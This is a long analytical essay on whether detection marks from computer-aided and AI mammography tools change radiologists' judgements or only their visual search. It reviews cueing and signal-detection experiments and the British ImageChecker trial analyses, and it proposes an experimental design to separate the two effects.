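Psychologists faced this problem in the Posner cueing paradigm, in which a cue shows where a target, if there is one, will probably appear. People detect targets better at the cued place, and the traditional explanation is that attention improves processing there. Eckstein, Shimozaki and Abbey (2002), in *The footprints of visual attention in the Posner cueing paradigm*, pointed out that viewers would show the same benefit if they processed the cued and uncued places equally well but gave more weight to evidence from the cued one.

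In their experiment, four observers each completed about 12,500 trials, deciding whether either of two blobs in visual noise had extra contrast. One blob had extra contrast on half of the trials, and on 80% of those trials it was the cued blob. The cue and the image lasted a fifth of a second in total, which was too short for the observers to move their eyes to the cued blob. They detected the extra contrast 82–89% of the time when it was in the cued blob and 65–73% of the time when it was in the other. A simulated observer that saw both blobs equally well, but weighted the evidence by the cue's reliability, showed a benefit of similar size.

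For each human observer, Eckstein and colleagues averaged the random noise from the trials on which the observer reported a target that wasn't there. The average shows the pattern the observer mistook for a target. The patterns at the cued and uncued places should have differed in shape if attention had sharpened processing, but only in strength if it had just changed the weight given to the evidence. The patterns were stronger at the cued place, with no statistically significant difference in shape. Simulations based on the small differences in shape produced a cueing benefit of less than two percentage points for two observers and an effect in the wrong direction for the other two. The observers' estimated weights for the cued place ranged from 76% to 88%, close to the ideal 80%.

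Half of the images in this experiment contained a target regardless of the cue, but the cue did change the odds at each place. Before the cue, each blob had a 25% chance of being a target. Afterwards, the cued blob had a 40% chance and the other had a 10% chance. A reader judging a particular patch can therefore have reason to respond to a cue even if it doesn't change the odds for the image as a whole. The observers had no time to move their eyes, so the cue cannot have worked by changing where they looked.

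Later experiments found that cues can affect both the signal and the bias. In *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable* (2019), Banerjee, Grover and colleagues showed 30 people four striped patches and an arrow pointing to one of them. The patches vanished for a tenth of a second and came back, sometimes with one tilted differently. Participants pressed one of five buttons to say which patch had changed, or that none had. Choosing one patch means rejecting the others, so calculating d′ and c separately for each place would have given wrong answers. The researchers instead used a model that treats the choice among all the places as a single decision.

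Discriminability (d′) was highest at the cued patch and about the same at the other three, whereas the bias towards reporting a change rose with the probability of a change at each patch. The two effects were uncorrelated across people, so an experimenter can't use the improvement in someone's d′ to infer how much the cue biased their decisions.

Those participants saw an arrow in the centre of the screen, whereas an aid usually draws its mark beside the finding. *Dissociable sensitivity and bias mechanisms mediate behavioral effects of exogenous attention* (2019) describes a closer case, in which conspicuous cues appeared near the patch. The cues lowered d′ at the cued place, probably because they interfered with seeing the patch. Once the analysis corrected for this interference, attention was found to raise d′ there. The bias towards the cued place was strong even without the correction.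 A mark on an image might likewise attract attention, obscure detail and encourage a report at the same time.

Attention can also make c stricter. In *Attention induces conservative subjective biases in visual perception*, Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues found that people can become more reluctant to report a target at an attended place, even though attention usually improves discriminability. They attribute this to attention making the signal less variable from trial to trial. If the typical signal from a faint target lies below the viewer's cutoff, steadier signals will cross it less often. A stricter c at a marked place might therefore come from attention to the place rather than distrust of the mark.

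### Cues about where to look and cues about what to expect

A mark on a mammogram draws the reader's attention to a place, and it may also indicate that cancer is more probable there. Laboratory researchers have tried to study these two kinds of information separately. Wyart, Nobre and Summerfield (2012), in *Dissociable prior influences of signal probability and relevance on visual contrast sensitivity*, asked people to detect faint signals in noise, with cues that predicted either which location was relevant or how probable a signal was. In conventional analyses, cues to location make detection more accurate. When signals are more frequent, people report them more often but don't distinguish them from noise any better.

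Wyart and colleagues also examined how chance resemblances between the noise and the signal affected each answer. When people knew which location was relevant, their correct detections depended more closely on the strength of the signal, which the researchers attribute to less internal noise. When people expected a signal, they raised more false alarms, and these depended more on signal-like patterns in the noise. The researchers propose that expectation raises the baseline activity of the units in the visual system that respond to the signal. If marks work like probability cues, they could make readers more likely to mistake a chance resemblance for cancer.

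Bang and Rahnev doubt that such results show a change in the sensory signal, because a change in the decision could produce the same statistical pattern. They used the timing of the cue to separate the two. A cue that arrives before an image could affect both how people see it and how they judge it, whereas one that arrives after all trace of the image has gone can affect only the judgement.

Thirty people watched a rapid series of 30 striped patches, each shown for a sixtieth of a second, and judged whether they tilted left or right on average. An arrow indicated the correct answer two-thirds of the time. In some blocks it appeared before the patches and in others half a second after them. The patches all appeared in the same spot, so each one erased the visual trace of the one before. Without this, traces can last a few hundred milliseconds, long enough for a late cue to strengthen them.

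The arrows shifted c more when they came after the patches than when they came before. The difference in c between left and right arrows was 0.82 for late arrows and 0.46 for early ones, and 25 of the 30 participants showed this ordering. Timing did not significantly change the arrows' effect on d′. Participants who responded strongly to the early arrows also tended to respond strongly to the late ones, with a correlation of 0.75, near the maximum of 0.82 that the reliability of the measurements allowed. The best possible use of the arrows would have produced a difference in c of 1.13, so participants were not overreacting.

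The experiment shows that a change in decisions alone can produce the whole effect of an early cue. It doesn't prove that early cues leave perception unchanged. Later results also leave the advantage of late cues uncertain. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026), late cues again shifted the criterion more than early ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data did not clearly favour either a real difference or none.

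The basic effect of probability cues on the criterion seems better supported. In *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation* (2026), 75 people had an average criterion (c) of −0.02 after a cue that a target was likely, 0.42 after a neutral cue and 0.69 after a cue that it was unlikely. Their sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly.

Brain recordings give more support to a sensory effect. In *Prior Expectations of Motion Direction Modulate Early Sensory Processing*, Aitken, Turner and Kok (2020) played sounds that predicted which way a pattern of dots would move. The sounds biased people's reports towards the predicted direction and altered the direction the researchers decoded from early brain signals.

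Practice may explain part of the disagreement. In *Prior probability cues bias sensory encoding with increasing task exposure*, Walsh, McGovern and colleagues (2024) had 12 people judge which of two overlaid striped patterns had the higher contrast, for an average of 5,750 trials each. The patterns flickered at different rates so that the researchers could separate the brain's responses to them. From the earliest trials, an arrow predicting the answer shifted activity over the motor areas towards the expected response. Only after about four hours of practice did a misleading arrow also weaken the visual signal that distinguished the higher-contrast pattern. Bang and Rahnev's experiment took about an hour. Experiments that short could miss effects on perception that build up slowly, and a radiologist may use the same aid for years. Walsh and colleagues caution that participants may simply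 have paid more attention to the pattern they expected to win, and that the result may not extend beyond judgements of contrast.

The early shift in motor activity may reflect participants preparing a movement without interpreting the patterns any differently, because the arrow predicted which button would be correct. *Additive and interactive effects of spatial attention and expectation on perceptual decisions* (2018) concludes that attention and how often people had to respond, both overall and at each location, could explain response times that had seemed to depend on how probable the signals were. An experiment on marks can reduce this problem by having the reader rate her suspicion before she chooses whether to recall, and by changing the direction of the rating scale from case to case.

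### What eye movements and reports of single findings add

Eye tracking can show whether a person looked at a target she missed, which hits and false alarms alone cannot. The experiments with yellow squares around every letter used both kinds of evidence. The squares were neutral, so they gave no reason to lower the criterion for reporting a T. *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing* (Hulleman, Li and Wolfe, 2025) reports that the squares had no effect on accuracy when there was no T. The students therefore found more of the faint Ts without becoming more willing to report one.

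Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with 20 other students, in which some displays appeared twice without squares. Students missed fewer of the faintest Ts on the second viewing only when it had squares, so practice can't explain the improvement. The researchers also compared how close the students' eyes came to the targets. When students missed a faint T without squares, even their nearest fixation was usually some distance away. When they missed one with squares, their nearest fixation was about as close as when they found the T, so the remaining misses of faint targets were mainly recognition errors.

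Showing each display twice also separates careless misses from systematic ones. A person who misses 20% of targets on each viewing by chance will miss only 4% of them both times, while a person who always misses the same targets will miss 20% both times. In the second experiment, most of the misses that the squares prevented were systematic, as one would expect if the squares drew students' eyes to places they habitually skipped.

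The evidence that the squares left processing unchanged is weaker, given the shorter fixations. In the second experiment, the squares also made students slower to find the more visible Ts, presumably because they stopped to check faint Ls they would otherwise have ignored.

Studies of real aids use several measures, which differ in how much they reveal about decisions:

| Measure | What an experimenter can learn | What remains uncertain |
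|---|---|---|
| Time to first look | Whether a cue brings the eyes to a target sooner | Whether the viewer recognises the target when she gets there |
| Area covered | Whether a cue leads people to search more or less of the image | How much they took in around each fixation |
| Dwell time | Whether a cue makes people study a place for longer | Whether they spent the time seeing the place better or weighing the cue |
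| Marking of individual findings | Whether a correct report refers to the real target | Whether the viewer looked at the places she didn't mark |
| Judgement given a look | Whether people report the same share of the things they look at | Whether they looked at comparable things with and without the cue |

Dwell time is especially easy to misread. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists reading mammograms with AI support spent longer looking at suspicious areas and less time on the rest of the breast. They could have spent the extra time examining texture and edges, or deciding whether to trust the software.

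Marking individual findings is more informative if readers also mark and rate findings they decide not to act on. An experimenter can then distinguish a cancer that the reader noticed and dismissed from one she never marked. But asking for these extra marks may change her behaviour, since she has to form an explicit opinion about spots she would normally have passed over.

The share of targets that people report after looking at them can be a misleading measure of their decisions, because a cue changes which targets they look at. Suppose an unaided reader looks at 60 of 100 cancers and reports 80% of them, or 48. A perfect search cue leads her to look at the other 40 as well. These are fainter, and by her usual standard she reports only 30% of them, or 12. Her reports rise from 48 to 60, but the share she reports after looking falls from 80% to 60%. The cue would seem to have made her stricter,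 even though she judges every cancer just as she would have without it. Comparing the same cancers with and without the cue helps only in part, because the reader may look at a given cancer for a different length of time in each condition.

### A design that isolates the effect on decisions

An experiment can avoid this problem by waiting until the reader has looked at a finding, then choosing at random whether to mark it. For example, once an eye tracker detected that her gaze had rested on a suspicious patch for one second, a computer could randomly either draw a mark around the patch or leave it plain. Up to that moment, the marked and unmarked patches would have received the same inspection on average, so any difference in her later ratings must come from the mark.

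The mark might still prompt a second, more careful look. To separate this from a change in judgement, half of the cases could have the image vanish before the mark appeared, with a burst of visual noise to erase any trace of the image, as in Bang and Rahnev's experiment. The reader would see only the outline of the breast, with or without a mark where the patch had been. If a mark still raised her rating, it would have changed her judgement of what she had already seen. In the other half, the image would stay on the screen, and any additional effect of the mark would show what the second look contributed.

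A further comparison would test whether readers treat the mark as evidence. All readers would see the same outline around the same patch, but some would learn that detection software had drawn it, and others that it only showed which patch to rate. The outline would attract attention and obscure detail equally in both groups, so if the first group rated the patches as more suspicious, the difference would have to come from their beliefs about the mark.

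The patches would need to include both cancers and benign findings, so that the experimenter could calculate d′ and c separately for marked and unmarked patches. They would also need to include findings that readers knew the software had examined and left unmarked, because a missing mark can be stronger evidence than a mark. Without these, the experiment could fail to detect when a missing mark reassures a reader enough to send home a woman with cancer.

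Random marks are unrelated to the truth, and readers who noticed this would stop trusting them. Most cases would therefore have to keep the software's real marks, with only a small fraction marked at random. This makes the experiment large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reports from 50% to 60% at the usual threshold for statistical significance, it would need almost 400 independent judgements in each condition, and more in practice because judgements by the same reader tend to be similar. Readers would also need to work with the aid for weeks beforehand, to learn how far to trust it and to allow time for the kind of slow perceptual change that Walsh and colleagues observed.

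## Do mammogram readers treat detection marks as evidence of cancer?

The most detailed evidence comes from a British trial of a breast-screening aid called ImageChecker, which researchers kept re-analysing for almost a decade. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) reports the trial, which the UK's Health Technology Assessment programme funded. Fifty experienced readers, 30 of them radiologists, judged the mammograms of 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer. Each reader judged the cases twice in random order, once with the aid's marks on a sheet of paper beside the films and once without.

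The marks did not significantly change average sensitivity or specificity. Taylor and colleagues then assembled a second set of cases that favoured the aid. A reader had previously missed each of its 44 cancers, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that the aid had marked. Among 35 readers, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81%, just short of statistical significance.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the aid marked too many harmless spots and missed too many subtle cancers, and that its marks cannot help readers decide. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that the marks did affect decisions, and that gains in some cases masked losses in others.

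### What the average concealed

*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) checks this by dividing the trial's cases according to what the aid had marked. An error here means failing to recall a woman with cancer or recalling a healthy one.

| Cases | Errors without marks | Errors with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the aid marked correctly | 14.0% | 12.4% |
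| Cancers it failed to mark | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Healthy women with no marks | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| Healthy women with at least one mark | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Only the change for healthy women with no marks is statistically significant. Readers wrongly recalled these women 163 times in 1,050 readings without the aid, and 102 times with it. Readers probably had doubts about something on the films and took the aid's blank sheet as reassurance. The aid could not have reduced these recalls by guiding their search, because a blank sheet doesn't point to anything.

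The timing supports this explanation. The researchers had told readers to examine the films in the normal way before turning to the sheet, so readers could not yet know whether it was blank, although some may have glanced at it first. If readers had only searched less carefully because help was coming, they should have made fewer false recalls among both marked and unmarked women. A search explanation is still possible, but it requires two effects that happened to cancel out in the marked group. Careless searching would have to lower false recalls by about six percentage points in both groups, while false marks raised them by about seven points in the marked group by drawing attention to harmless spots.

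The aid put at least one mark on the mammograms of 99 of the 120 healthy women. Even if it had also marked every woman with cancer, a mark somewhere on the films would have multiplied the odds of cancer by only about 1.2. Readers therefore had good reason to pay more attention to a sheet with no marks than to a marked one.

Readers did not defer to every mark. Without the aid, they missed cancers 741 times in 2,994 readings, and in 314 of those misses the aid had marked the cancer correctly. If the marks had led readers to recall all 314 and had caused no new misses, the miss rate would have fallen from 25% to 14%. With the marks visible, readers still missed correctly marked cancers 279 times. If they looked where the marks pointed, most of these misses were recognition or decision errors.

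Still, when a reader's verdict on a cancer differed between her readings with and without the aid, the direction of the change depended on whether the aid had correctly marked that cancer. For correctly marked cancers, the reading with the aid was better 147 times and worse 113 times. For cancers the aid had failed to mark, it was better 73 times and worse 89 times. Alberdi and colleagues calculate that chance would produce a contrast this large about 3% of the time. That figure is probably too low, because their test treats the verdicts as independent when they all came from the same 50 readers and 60 cancers.

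### Cancers that the aid had missed

The trial contained few cancers that the aid had left unmarked, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled a set with many more for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). They explain that they wanted only to estimate how often readers make mistakes when the aid does. Twenty readers from the trial judged 60 new cases with the aid's marks. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the aid had failed to mark 20 of these cancers. It had placed marks only in the wrong places in 11 of those 20 cases and no marks in the other nine.

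Because the readers' sensitivity was only 52%, the team recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without marks. This second group's sensitivity was 68%. Six of its most experienced readers then re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was. Based on their comments, the researchers excluded six cancers as probably invisible on the films. The table shows the results for the remaining 24 cancers.

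| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 cancers recalled | 61% | 73% |
| 10 correctly marked cancers | 81% | 90% |
| 9 cancers with marks only elsewhere | 55% | 67% |
| 5 cancers in cases with no marks | 33% | 54% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 90% | 86% |

The contrast between 33% and 54% has become the best-known result of this research, but it is based on five cancers. The researchers also did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with the aid were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it.

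The row for correctly marked cancers gives some reason to suspect that the groups differed from the start. The group with the aid recalled nine percentage points fewer of these cancers, although a mark is very unlikely to prevent a reader from finding the cancer it sits on. This difference is not statistically significant, but if it reflects a general difference between the groups, the aid caused only part of the differences in the other rows.

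When hit rates are converted into standard deviations with the z function, the aided group's rate is lower by 0.40 for correctly marked cancers, 0.31 for cancers in cases marked only elsewhere, and 0.54 for cancers in cases with no marks. In signal detection theory, applying a single stricter criterion to every case, whatever its marks, would lower all three by the same amount. It would also reduce false recalls, which were somewhat lower in the aided group. Most of the contrast could therefore come from aided readers demanding more evidence in every case. The aid might have raised their threshold, or they might have been stricter readers to begin with.

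The results for the six cancers that the researchers set aside support the same conclusion. The published percentages imply that readers without the aid recalled these women a little under half the time, and readers with it less than a fifth. If the cancers really were invisible, neither group can have been responding to them. The experienced readers described most of these films as dense and of poor technical quality, which may have given the unaided group other reasons for concern. The aided group either noticed fewer of these problems or was less troubled by them.

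The set also misled readers about how well the aid worked. The aid had missed between 27% and 35% of the cancers in each set of cases in the trial, but it missed two-thirds of them here, and nobody warned the readers. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the proportion of missed cancers was unchanged, and five found the marks more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. Readers who had learned in the trial to trust the absence of a mark would have trusted it too much here. The experiment may show what happens when an aid's performance suddenly drops, but it probably overstates the harm in ordinary use.

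### Following individual findings

Both studies counted women recalled, so they could not show whether a reader had recalled a woman for her cancer or for something else. In 2008, Alberdi and colleagues re-analysed the trial's paper reports, on which readers had drawn the position of each finding and rated their suspicion from 1 to 5. They left out the cancers that every reader had recalled in both conditions. An expert located 82 signs of cancer in the remaining 45 cases, and the aid had correctly marked 48 of them. The table shows how the marks changed readers' reports, in percentage points. "Called suspicious" means a rating of 3 or more.

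| Finding | Recorded at all | Called suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of cancer with a correct mark | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Signs of cancer without a correct mark | −4.7 | −3.7 |
| Harmless areas with a false mark | +12.3 | +4.9 |

Alberdi and colleagues concluded from this evidence that readers used marks to assess findings they had already noticed. In a later handbook chapter, they make the stronger claim that readers treated many findings as more suspicious with the aid, although the readers had also considered those findings without it.

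Readers' responses to false marks do not establish that they treat marks as evidence of cancer. For every 1,000 harmless areas with a false mark, readers recorded 123 more areas than they did without the aid. They called 49 more suspicious and rated the other 74 as probably harmless. A cue that only guided search could produce this result by showing readers more spots. Alberdi and colleagues accept that the unwanted increase may be partly a by-product of the aid's intended effect.

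There is weak evidence that correct marks also affected how readers interpreted findings. For every 1,000 opportunities, readers recorded 16 more signs of cancer but called 20 more suspicious, so the number they recorded with low suspicion fell by four. Noticing more findings cannot by itself reduce that number, so at least a few findings must have moved from low suspicion to high, as one would expect if marks affected interpretation. But with 48 signs and 50 readers, four in 1,000 is about ten judgements in the whole trial. In a broader count of everything the aid had correctly marked, findings recorded and findings called suspicious both rose by 2.8 points, which shows no such shift. A mark could also have raised a reader's suspicion by prompting a second, closer look, without serving as evidence itself.

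The losses on unmarked cancers are larger, and a search-only cue that worked as intended would not cause them. The aid therefore did more than add to what readers found, but readers may have either overlooked these cancers or seen and dismissed them.

The reports cannot separate these possibilities, because readers had to judge a finding before recording it. The researchers asked them to draw whatever might indicate cancer or needed further investigation. A reader who noticed a shadow and dismissed it could leave the paper blank, just like a reader who had never looked at it. The same problem affects the 12.3-point rise for false marks. Some false marks may have fallen on harmless spots that the reader had already seen but would not have recorded without the mark.

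A more direct test would compare a reader's two ratings of each finding that she recorded in both readings. The reports contained these ratings, but the 2008 tables give changes in totals, which mix findings that readers re-rated with findings they newly noticed or overlooked.

The re-analysis also counted recalls made for the wrong reason, in which a reader recalled a woman with cancer but did not identify the cancer as suspicious. There were 196 of these with the aid and 196 without it, about 13.5% of recalls in each condition. If false marks often persuaded readers to recall women for harmless findings, one would expect more of these recalls with the aid. Only 78 of them occurred in both conditions, so individual readings often differed even though the totals were equal.

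Such instability is normal in this work. Across the whole trial, about 28% of decisions differed between a reader's two readings of the same case. This instability also complicates the claim that the aid harmed the best readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) sorted the trial's readers by skill and its cancers by difficulty. With the aid, sensitivity rose by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less skilled readers on the easier cancers, but fell by 14.5 points for the six most skilled readers on the 15 hardest.

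That fall amounts to about 13 decisions, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the results. They also measured skill by performance without the aid. Some of the top six were probably lucky in that reading and would have done worse in any second one, with or without marks. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence, because skill on their measure was only weakly related to sensitivity. The 2008 re-analysis largely avoided the problem by defining skill from both readings together. It also estimated that the most skilled readers missed more with the aid, though for findings of medium difficulty. The harm to the best readers may be real, but its size is very uncertain.

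### What readers said about the marks

Several studies asked readers about the marks or listened while they worked. Hartswood, Procter and Williams (1998), in *Prompting in practice*, gave five Scottish radiologists an experimental aid called PROMAM and about 2,000 archived cases. During training, the researchers told them to use a mark only as a cue to examine that place, and to judge any finding by the film alone. After 11 of the 16 sessions with marks, radiologists said the marks had affected at least one recall decision.

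Some of these were search effects, in which a mark pointed to something the radiologist had overlooked. In others, the radiologist had already seen the finding. One radiologist had been undecided about a woman and recalled her because the aid had marked the spot. Radiologists also described a missing mark as reassuring, and one added that it might sometimes be "falsely reassuring".

In *Computer-Aided Mammography*, Hartswood and Procter (1999) asked three radiologists to think aloud while reading 144 cases with PROMAM's marks. One compared a mark to a first reader's opinion. He said he might let a faint finding go if he saw it first, but not if somebody else had already picked it out. Another was reassured when the aid left an asymmetry unmarked, because it had "seen it and dismissed it". *'Repairing' the Machine* (Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, 2003) reports similar remarks from readers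 observed at work during the British trial. One reader, looking at dense breasts that were hard to interpret, said she probably wouldn't have recalled the woman without the mark, but probably would with it.

These remarks are the most direct evidence that marks influenced interpretation, because they concern findings that the readers had already seen and were weighing. But people often can't tell what has influenced them, and a reader who says she would otherwise not have recalled a woman can't know that. The think-aloud study also asked radiologists to rate every mark, which made them pay more attention to the marks than they would in a busy clinic. The remarks show that marks sometimes changed a decision, but give little indication of how often.

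Readers also ignored marks. One of the three radiologists could not see what a mark referred to, considered recalling the woman anyway, and decided against it. Readers soon learned where false marks usually appeared, such as along the edge of the film, and some barely checked those places. They also learned to predict which harmless findings the aid would mark, though one estimated that she was right only about half the time. A mark that a reader fully expects whether or not the finding is cancer is close to a neutral cue, so readers had good reason to dismiss such marks.

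Hartswood, Procter and Williams looked for the same influence in the radiologists' recalls. One radiologist had read each case with marks, and another had read it without them. The researchers took the cases that only one of the two had recalled and checked whether the aid had marked the finding that led to the recall. It had marked that finding in 51% of the cases recalled only with marks and 32% of those recalled only without them. The researchers think this suggests that marks influenced decisions, but concede that readers might instead have detected more of the marked findings.

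The counts behind the percentages don't fit that alternative well. Radiologists who saw the marks made 35 of these recalls for marked findings, and those who didn't made 31, so on balance the marks can't have added many detections. Most of the difference came from unmarked findings, which led to 34 recalls with the aid and 65 without it. As in the British trial, the absence of a mark seems to have mattered more than its presence. The radiologists may have discounted unmarked findings or searched for them less carefully.

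The comparison has weaknesses. Different radiologists read each case with and without marks, and the stricter ones may have done more of the reading with marks. The checking also differed, because radiologists who had the marks noted for themselves whether one fitted the finding, while for the other recalls a member of the research team and then another radiologist decided this afterwards. If the radiologists with marks were more generous in judging the fit, some of their 35 belong among the 34.

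### Larger marks and altered marks

If readers treat marks as evidence, they should respond more to marks that indicate a higher probability of cancer. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, using a later version of ImageChecker that drew larger marks where it calculated that cancer was more likely. After two months of training and practice with the aid, eight readers examined about 10,000 mammograms from routine screening.

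Readers recalled women more often when the marks were larger. Among healthy women whose marks indicated a possible mass, they recalled 10% of those with a large mark and 5% of those with only small ones. Among women with cancerous masses, they recalled 94% and 71%, respectively. For cancers that the aid had marked only as calcium deposits, mark size made no significant difference to recall.

Readers would recall women with large marks more often if they used the size of a mark as evidence, but also if they ignored it, because the software draws large marks where findings look suspicious and readers recall women whose findings look suspicious. Gilbert and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had no readings of the same films by the same readers without marks. The same problem applies to their finding that readers recalled 7% of healthy women with marks and 2% of those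 without. Gilbert and colleagues report that Taylor and colleagues' second set of cases had produced a similar result. Readers in that study responded more to marks that the aid had circled to show greater confidence, again perhaps because those findings looked worse.

Gilbert and colleagues also conclude that missing marks did not mislead readers, because readers recalled 29 women whose cancers the aid had not marked. But 193 women had unmarked cancers, and without a comparison, we can't tell whether unaided readers would have recalled more of them. Many of the 193 were diagnosed only years later, so there may have been nothing to see at the time.

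Changing the marks on the same films removes the link between a finding's appearance and whether it is marked. Zheng and colleagues did this in experiments published in 2001 and 2004, which Alberdi and colleagues summarise in their handbook chapter. Seven radiologists read digitised mammograms under five conditions, one without marks and four in which the researchers varied how many cancers the aid missed and how many false marks it made. With less accurate marks, the radiologists missed significantly more cancers in unmarked areas. Because the films were the same, the cancers were equally visible in every condition, whereas in studies that compare marked cancers with unmarked ones, one group may be harder to see than the other.

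Taplin and colleagues (2006) found the same pattern when 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without an aid. With the aid, they recognised more of the visible cancers it had marked but fewer of those it had not. Missing more unmarked cancers is the best-supported harm of these aids, because separate teams have found it and two of their studies, unlike Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 experiment, had the same readers judge the films with and without marks. Neither of these same-reader studies shows whether the radiologists had looked at the cancers they failed to report.

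### How far do the results apply to current AI?

Outside the laboratory, the older aids did not do well. Alberdi and colleagues describe a study by Fenton and colleagues (2007) of more than 200,000 women at 43 American centres. Radiologists who used an aid recalled more women and ordered more biopsies, without a matching gain in sensitivity. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* covered a later period, when X-rays were digital. Sensitivity was 85.3% with an aid and 87.3% without one, and specificity was about 91.5% either way. The study also found no benefit when it compared the aided and unaided readings of each of 107 radiologists who had done both. These figures show that the aids failed to help, but not whether the marks swayed readers' judgements, distracted them or simply gave them no new information.

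The British trial may be a poor guide to the *size* of any effect today. Its readers had little experience with the aid, worked alone, and judged a set in which a third of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in screening. Because cancer is so rare in screening, a missing mark reassures readers correctly far more often than it could mislead them. They may therefore come to rely on the aid more than readers in a trial, who see unmarked cancers more often.

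Better software also makes a missing mark more informative. The version that Gilbert and colleagues used had correctly marked 80 of the 85 cancers that readers had originally found at that screening, while leaving 36% of healthy women without a mark. For cancers of that kind, a missing mark lowered the odds at least sixfold. A reader who had already examined the films would learn less from it, but probably still something. When software makes fewer false marks, each mark is also stronger evidence of cancer. Readers using today's more accurate systems therefore have better reason than those in the British trial to let either the presence or the absence of a mark influence them.

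The case for ignoring the marks has weakened in another way. Hartswood, Procter and Williams had no evidence that PROMAM could detect anything a radiologist could not see, and wanted radiologists to understand that it was more thorough than they were but not more perceptive. On that assumption, a reader who looks at a marked spot and sees nothing can safely dismiss the mark. But if current AI can detect signs that are invisible to her, dismissing those marks will lead her to miss cancers that the software has found.

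Results from current AI can be just as ambiguous, such as the 2025 eye-tracking study's finding that readers looked longer at suspicious areas. Many systems now also attach a score to each mark or to the whole mammogram, which encourages readers to treat it as evidence. If readers change their verdicts with such a system, the score may be responsible, so testing whether location marks alone affect judgement requires showing them without scores.

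## How do cues change the search of everything they do not mark?

A cue that affected only search could still make a person miss targets she would otherwise have reported. Suppose a reader examines the mammograms of 100 women with cancer. Unaided, she looks at 80 of the cancers and reports 75% of those, or 60. An aid then marks 80 of the 100 cancers. She looks at every mark but stops searching sooner, so she looks at only eight of the 20 unmarked cancers instead of 16. She still reports 75% of the cancers she looks at.

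| Cancers | Looked at without the aid | Looked at with the aid | Reported without the aid | Reported with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 marked | 64 | 80 | 48 | 60 |
| 20 unmarked | 16 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| All 100 | 80 | 88 | 60 | 66 |

She reports more cancers in total but only half as many of the unmarked ones, although she judges what she sees exactly as before. She would also look at fewer harmless spots in the unmarked areas, so she would raise fewer false alarms there. A stricter criterion for unmarked findings would have the same two effects, so either that or reduced search could explain the missed unmarked cancers in the British data.

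Choosing when to stop searching counts as part of search here, even though it is a decision in the everyday sense, because it concerns places the reader has not yet examined. Psychologists call the point at which a person gives up and answers "nothing there" the quitting threshold. People need a rule for stopping because they remember poorly where they have looked and rarely manage to check everything.

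### Covering less of the image

In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 people without medical training as they looked for a target in visual noise. Some had a simulated aid that marked 75% of targets and 10% of non-targets. The marks mainly showed where a target might be in the first experiment, and mainly helped people tell which items were targets in the second.

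In both experiments, people given marks examined a smaller share of the search area. In the first, the marks improved discriminability (d′) overall, but people missed unmarked targets more often than they missed comparable targets without the aid. In the second, the marks neither improved discriminability nor significantly increased misses of unmarked targets. Searching less of an image therefore doesn't always mean missing more targets. When items are easy to find but hard to identify, a person may miss little by skipping the areas between them.

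The first experiment seems to show that the marks made people quit early. However, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, point out that response times in the 2012 study did not differ as one would expect if people had quit early. Some images also had several marks, which makes the times hard to interpret.

### Reliable and unreliable cues

Moher and colleagues therefore ran a simpler experiment online, with 163 people. Each display contained 12 letters on a background resembling breast tissue. A third of the displays had a T among the Ls, and the rest had only Ls. One group saw no cues. In the other two groups, a red circle surrounded one letter in every display with a T and in half of those without one. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time in the group with reliable cues and 25% of the time in the group with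 unreliable ones. The researchers didn't tell participants how reliable the circles were.

| | No cues | Unreliable cues | Reliable cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts reported, all displays | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Ts reported when circled | – | 84% | 89% |
| Ts reported when another letter was circled | – | 62% | 42% |
| Time to answer "no T" correctly, with a circle | – | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |
| Time to answer "no T" correctly, without a circle | 4.4 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

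The reliable circles helped overall, but when a circle surrounded the wrong letter, people found far fewer Ts than the group without cues did. People with reliable circles also answered "no T" about a second sooner than the other groups, even when a display had no circle, and a further quarter of a second sooner when it had one. They seem to have formed a general habit of shorter searches, which seeing a circle shortened a little more. Displays without a circle never contained a T, which complicates the comparison, but participants apparently didn't realise this, since those with reliable cues guessed that such displays had a T 18% of the time.

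Some of this quitting was reasonable. Once a person had checked the circled letter and found an L, the chance that there was a T elsewhere was 20% in the reliable group and 43% in the unreliable group, compared with 33% for people who saw no cues. Continuing to search was therefore less worthwhile in the reliable group. Participants had some sense of this, estimating the chances at 23% and 37%. By the same reasoning, people with unreliable cues should have searched longer than people without cues, but they did not search significantly longer.

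The experiment had no eye tracking, so it cannot show that people missed the uncircled Ts because they never looked at them. The letters were faint and hard to tell apart, and people missed 11% of Ts even when a reliable circle marked the T. Someone might have looked at an uncircled T, been unsure, and dismissed it because the circle was elsewhere. Dismissing letters more quickly would also have shortened the search.

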